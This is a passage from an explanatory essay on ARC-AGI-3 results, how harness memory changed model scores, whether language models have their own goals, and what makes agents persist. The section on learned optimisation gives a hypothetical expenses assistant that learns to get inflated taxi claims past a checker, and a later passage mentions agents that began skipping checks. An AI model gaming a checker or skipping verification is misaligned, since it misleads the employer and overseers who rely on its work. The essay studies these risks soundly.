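The harness had a large effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work the game out again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted older history instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test on its own model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores exclude provider-specific settings so that models can be compared fairly.

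In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on games that it keeps private. In its Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
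|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered when the model had better memory, but more reasoning usually helped when it had only notes, presumably because it had to rebuild its understanding of the game from them. The score with reasoning switched off is an exception. The model may have done more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept, but ARC Prize doesn't explain the result.

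The weights were the same in both harnesses, so the gap must come from how each harness managed the model's context. In the Standard harness, Astra had to choose what to write down before it was clear what would matter, a difficulty that compaction and notes also cause in office work. Its notes were good, with a compact notation it invented for the position of objects, the effect of each control and the steps still to take. But they lost enough information to lower its score by more than a third of the maximum.

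The Standard harness is better for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing them with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment before. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in that harness at maximum effort. However, the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

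ARC Prize's later results include GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. The list omits the harness used for each, but its 99.95% figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the others probably come from similar conditions.

Memory can't explain the whole rise since March. No model had reached 1% at launch, and Astra scored 62.7% in a harness without its provider's memory features. Most of that improvement must have come from training, and as with the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, some of it may have come from practice on similar material. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tried to limit how much such practice helped by making the private games differ from the 25 public ones. AdA's results suggest that practice on varied games would teach a general habit of testing actions, which would be a real ability even if it came from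 targeted training.

These scores are strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can explore. Astra learned how unfamiliar games work by playing them, and kept what it learned entirely in context. In a separate setup with a code interpreter, it wrote programs to model a game and then checked their predictions against what happened.

ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. This makes exploration easier than in the bandit. A key that moves a block once will move it again under the same conditions, but one failed play reveals little about a slot machine. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a model would give an unlucky courier another chance, or that it could explore well in the lawsuits and elections that Patel worries about.

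### Whether a text predictor has goals

*ARC-AGI-3* also counts setting goals among the abilities it tests. But the prompt tells the model to win, so the designers have already set the goal, and the model only has to work out what they meant by winning. This takes skill, just as it does for a new employee to work out what her manager wants.

According to one view, a language model has no goals of its own because of how it learns. Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce the error

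−log *p*(next token | text so far)

on text that people have already written. The prediction can't change which token comes next, so training never rewards the network for steering events, any more than accurate forecasts reward a meteorologist for making it rain. The pseudonymous writer janus developed this view in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. A model that continues a prosecutor's speech argues for conviction, and the same model argues for acquittal if the text is the defence's. On this account, the goals belong to the characters in the text and change when the text does.

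But a program can carry out whatever action the model predicts. If the text is the log of an engineer who keeps working until the tests pass, and the program runs each command the model writes, the system keeps working too. It meets the definition of agency used here even if the network has no desires. Its goal may be fragile, since the system could stop if a passage makes giving up a likely continuation. The argument about prediction also stops applying once a developer uses RL, because the model's actions then affect its later inputs and its reward.

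Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known argument on the other side in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser that searches for good weights, and they argue that it may find a network that is itself an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. This is more likely when tasks vary widely, because one search procedure can take less capacity than storing a separate response for every situation. Gwern explained in-context learning in much the same way.

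The network's own objective could differ from the one used in training. Suppose a company trains its expenses assistant by rewarding it whenever the accounts department's checker accepts a claim. The assistant might learn to apply the policy correctly, or to get claims past the checker any way it can. Both behaviours earn the same reward as long as the checker makes no mistakes. If the checker later fails to notice inflated taxi fares, only an assistant that learned to apply the policy will keep filing honest claims.

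In-context learning lends this argument some support. Von Oswald and colleagues found small transformers whose layers behaved like gradient descent, so training can produce an optimisation process inside a network. But that process only reduced the error on the examples in the prompt. It couldn't obtain easier examples, and training hadn't rewarded it for doing so. Learning to learn doesn't by itself give a network a goal about the world.

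RL² and AdA come closer, since their training rewarded them for getting results from an environment. But we can't tell from their behaviour whether the networks search for plans or follow a learned routine, such as trying untested combinations and repeating whatever worked. The difference matters for Hubinger's argument because an agent that searches could find new ways to reach a mistaken objective, while one that follows a routine is more likely to just fail in an unfamiliar setting.

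### Where persistence comes from

Current agents often work on a task for hours, as METR's time horizons suggest. Software, RL and in-context learning all contribute to this, and most published results don't separate their effects.

The simplest part of an agent is the software, a short program that gives the model the current state, carries out the model's chosen action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model signals that it is done or the budget runs out. Without this loop, the model would produce one reply and stop. But a loop can also keep an incompetent agent going. AutoGPT, a popular program from 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop, and users often found that it repeated itself or drifted from the task. The models that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 also had software that repeatedly prompted them for the next move.

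In-context learning makes the repetition useful because earlier failures remain in the model's context. This is probably why keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning in context helped so much. OpenAI observed that the model then followed more coherent strategies, with the same weights and the same type of loop. If persistence means returning to a plan after a setback, it will be hard for a model whose plan is not in its context, however RL has trained it.

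RL affects what the model does with that record. It can reward a model for finishing tasks, recovering from errors and checking its work, which text prediction encourages only to the extent that the people in the text did these things. The closest controlled evidence comes from Mirtaheri and colleagues, whose agents gained more from transcripts of earlier attempts than from RL. But the agents also began to skip checks, and RL restored some of them. The researchers started from a finished model, so their comparison measures only the effect of the RL they added and can't show how much of the agents' persistence came from the developer's own training.

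RL is probably the main reason current agents persist better than AutoGPT did, given that GPT-4 could already run in a loop and learn from its context. But models and context windows also grew over the same years, which may explain some of the improvement. A developer could separate the causes by running one model before and after its RL training, in the same loop, with and without its history. If the pretrained version persisted nearly as well when it could see its history, prediction and context would explain more of the improvement. No developer seems to have published this comparison for a leading model.

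How much an agent explores also depends on what its developer allows. An agent can restart a game without consequences, but a company wouldn't want its expenses assistant to submit a false claim to learn what the checker notices. Developers therefore have reasons to train some kinds of exploration out of a model. The assistant that Amodei described would ask the staff questions, which is also exploration and usually takes only a minute of someone's time. But it would have to recognise which of its assumptions were guesses, and a model that has seen many similar claims may be too confident to ask.
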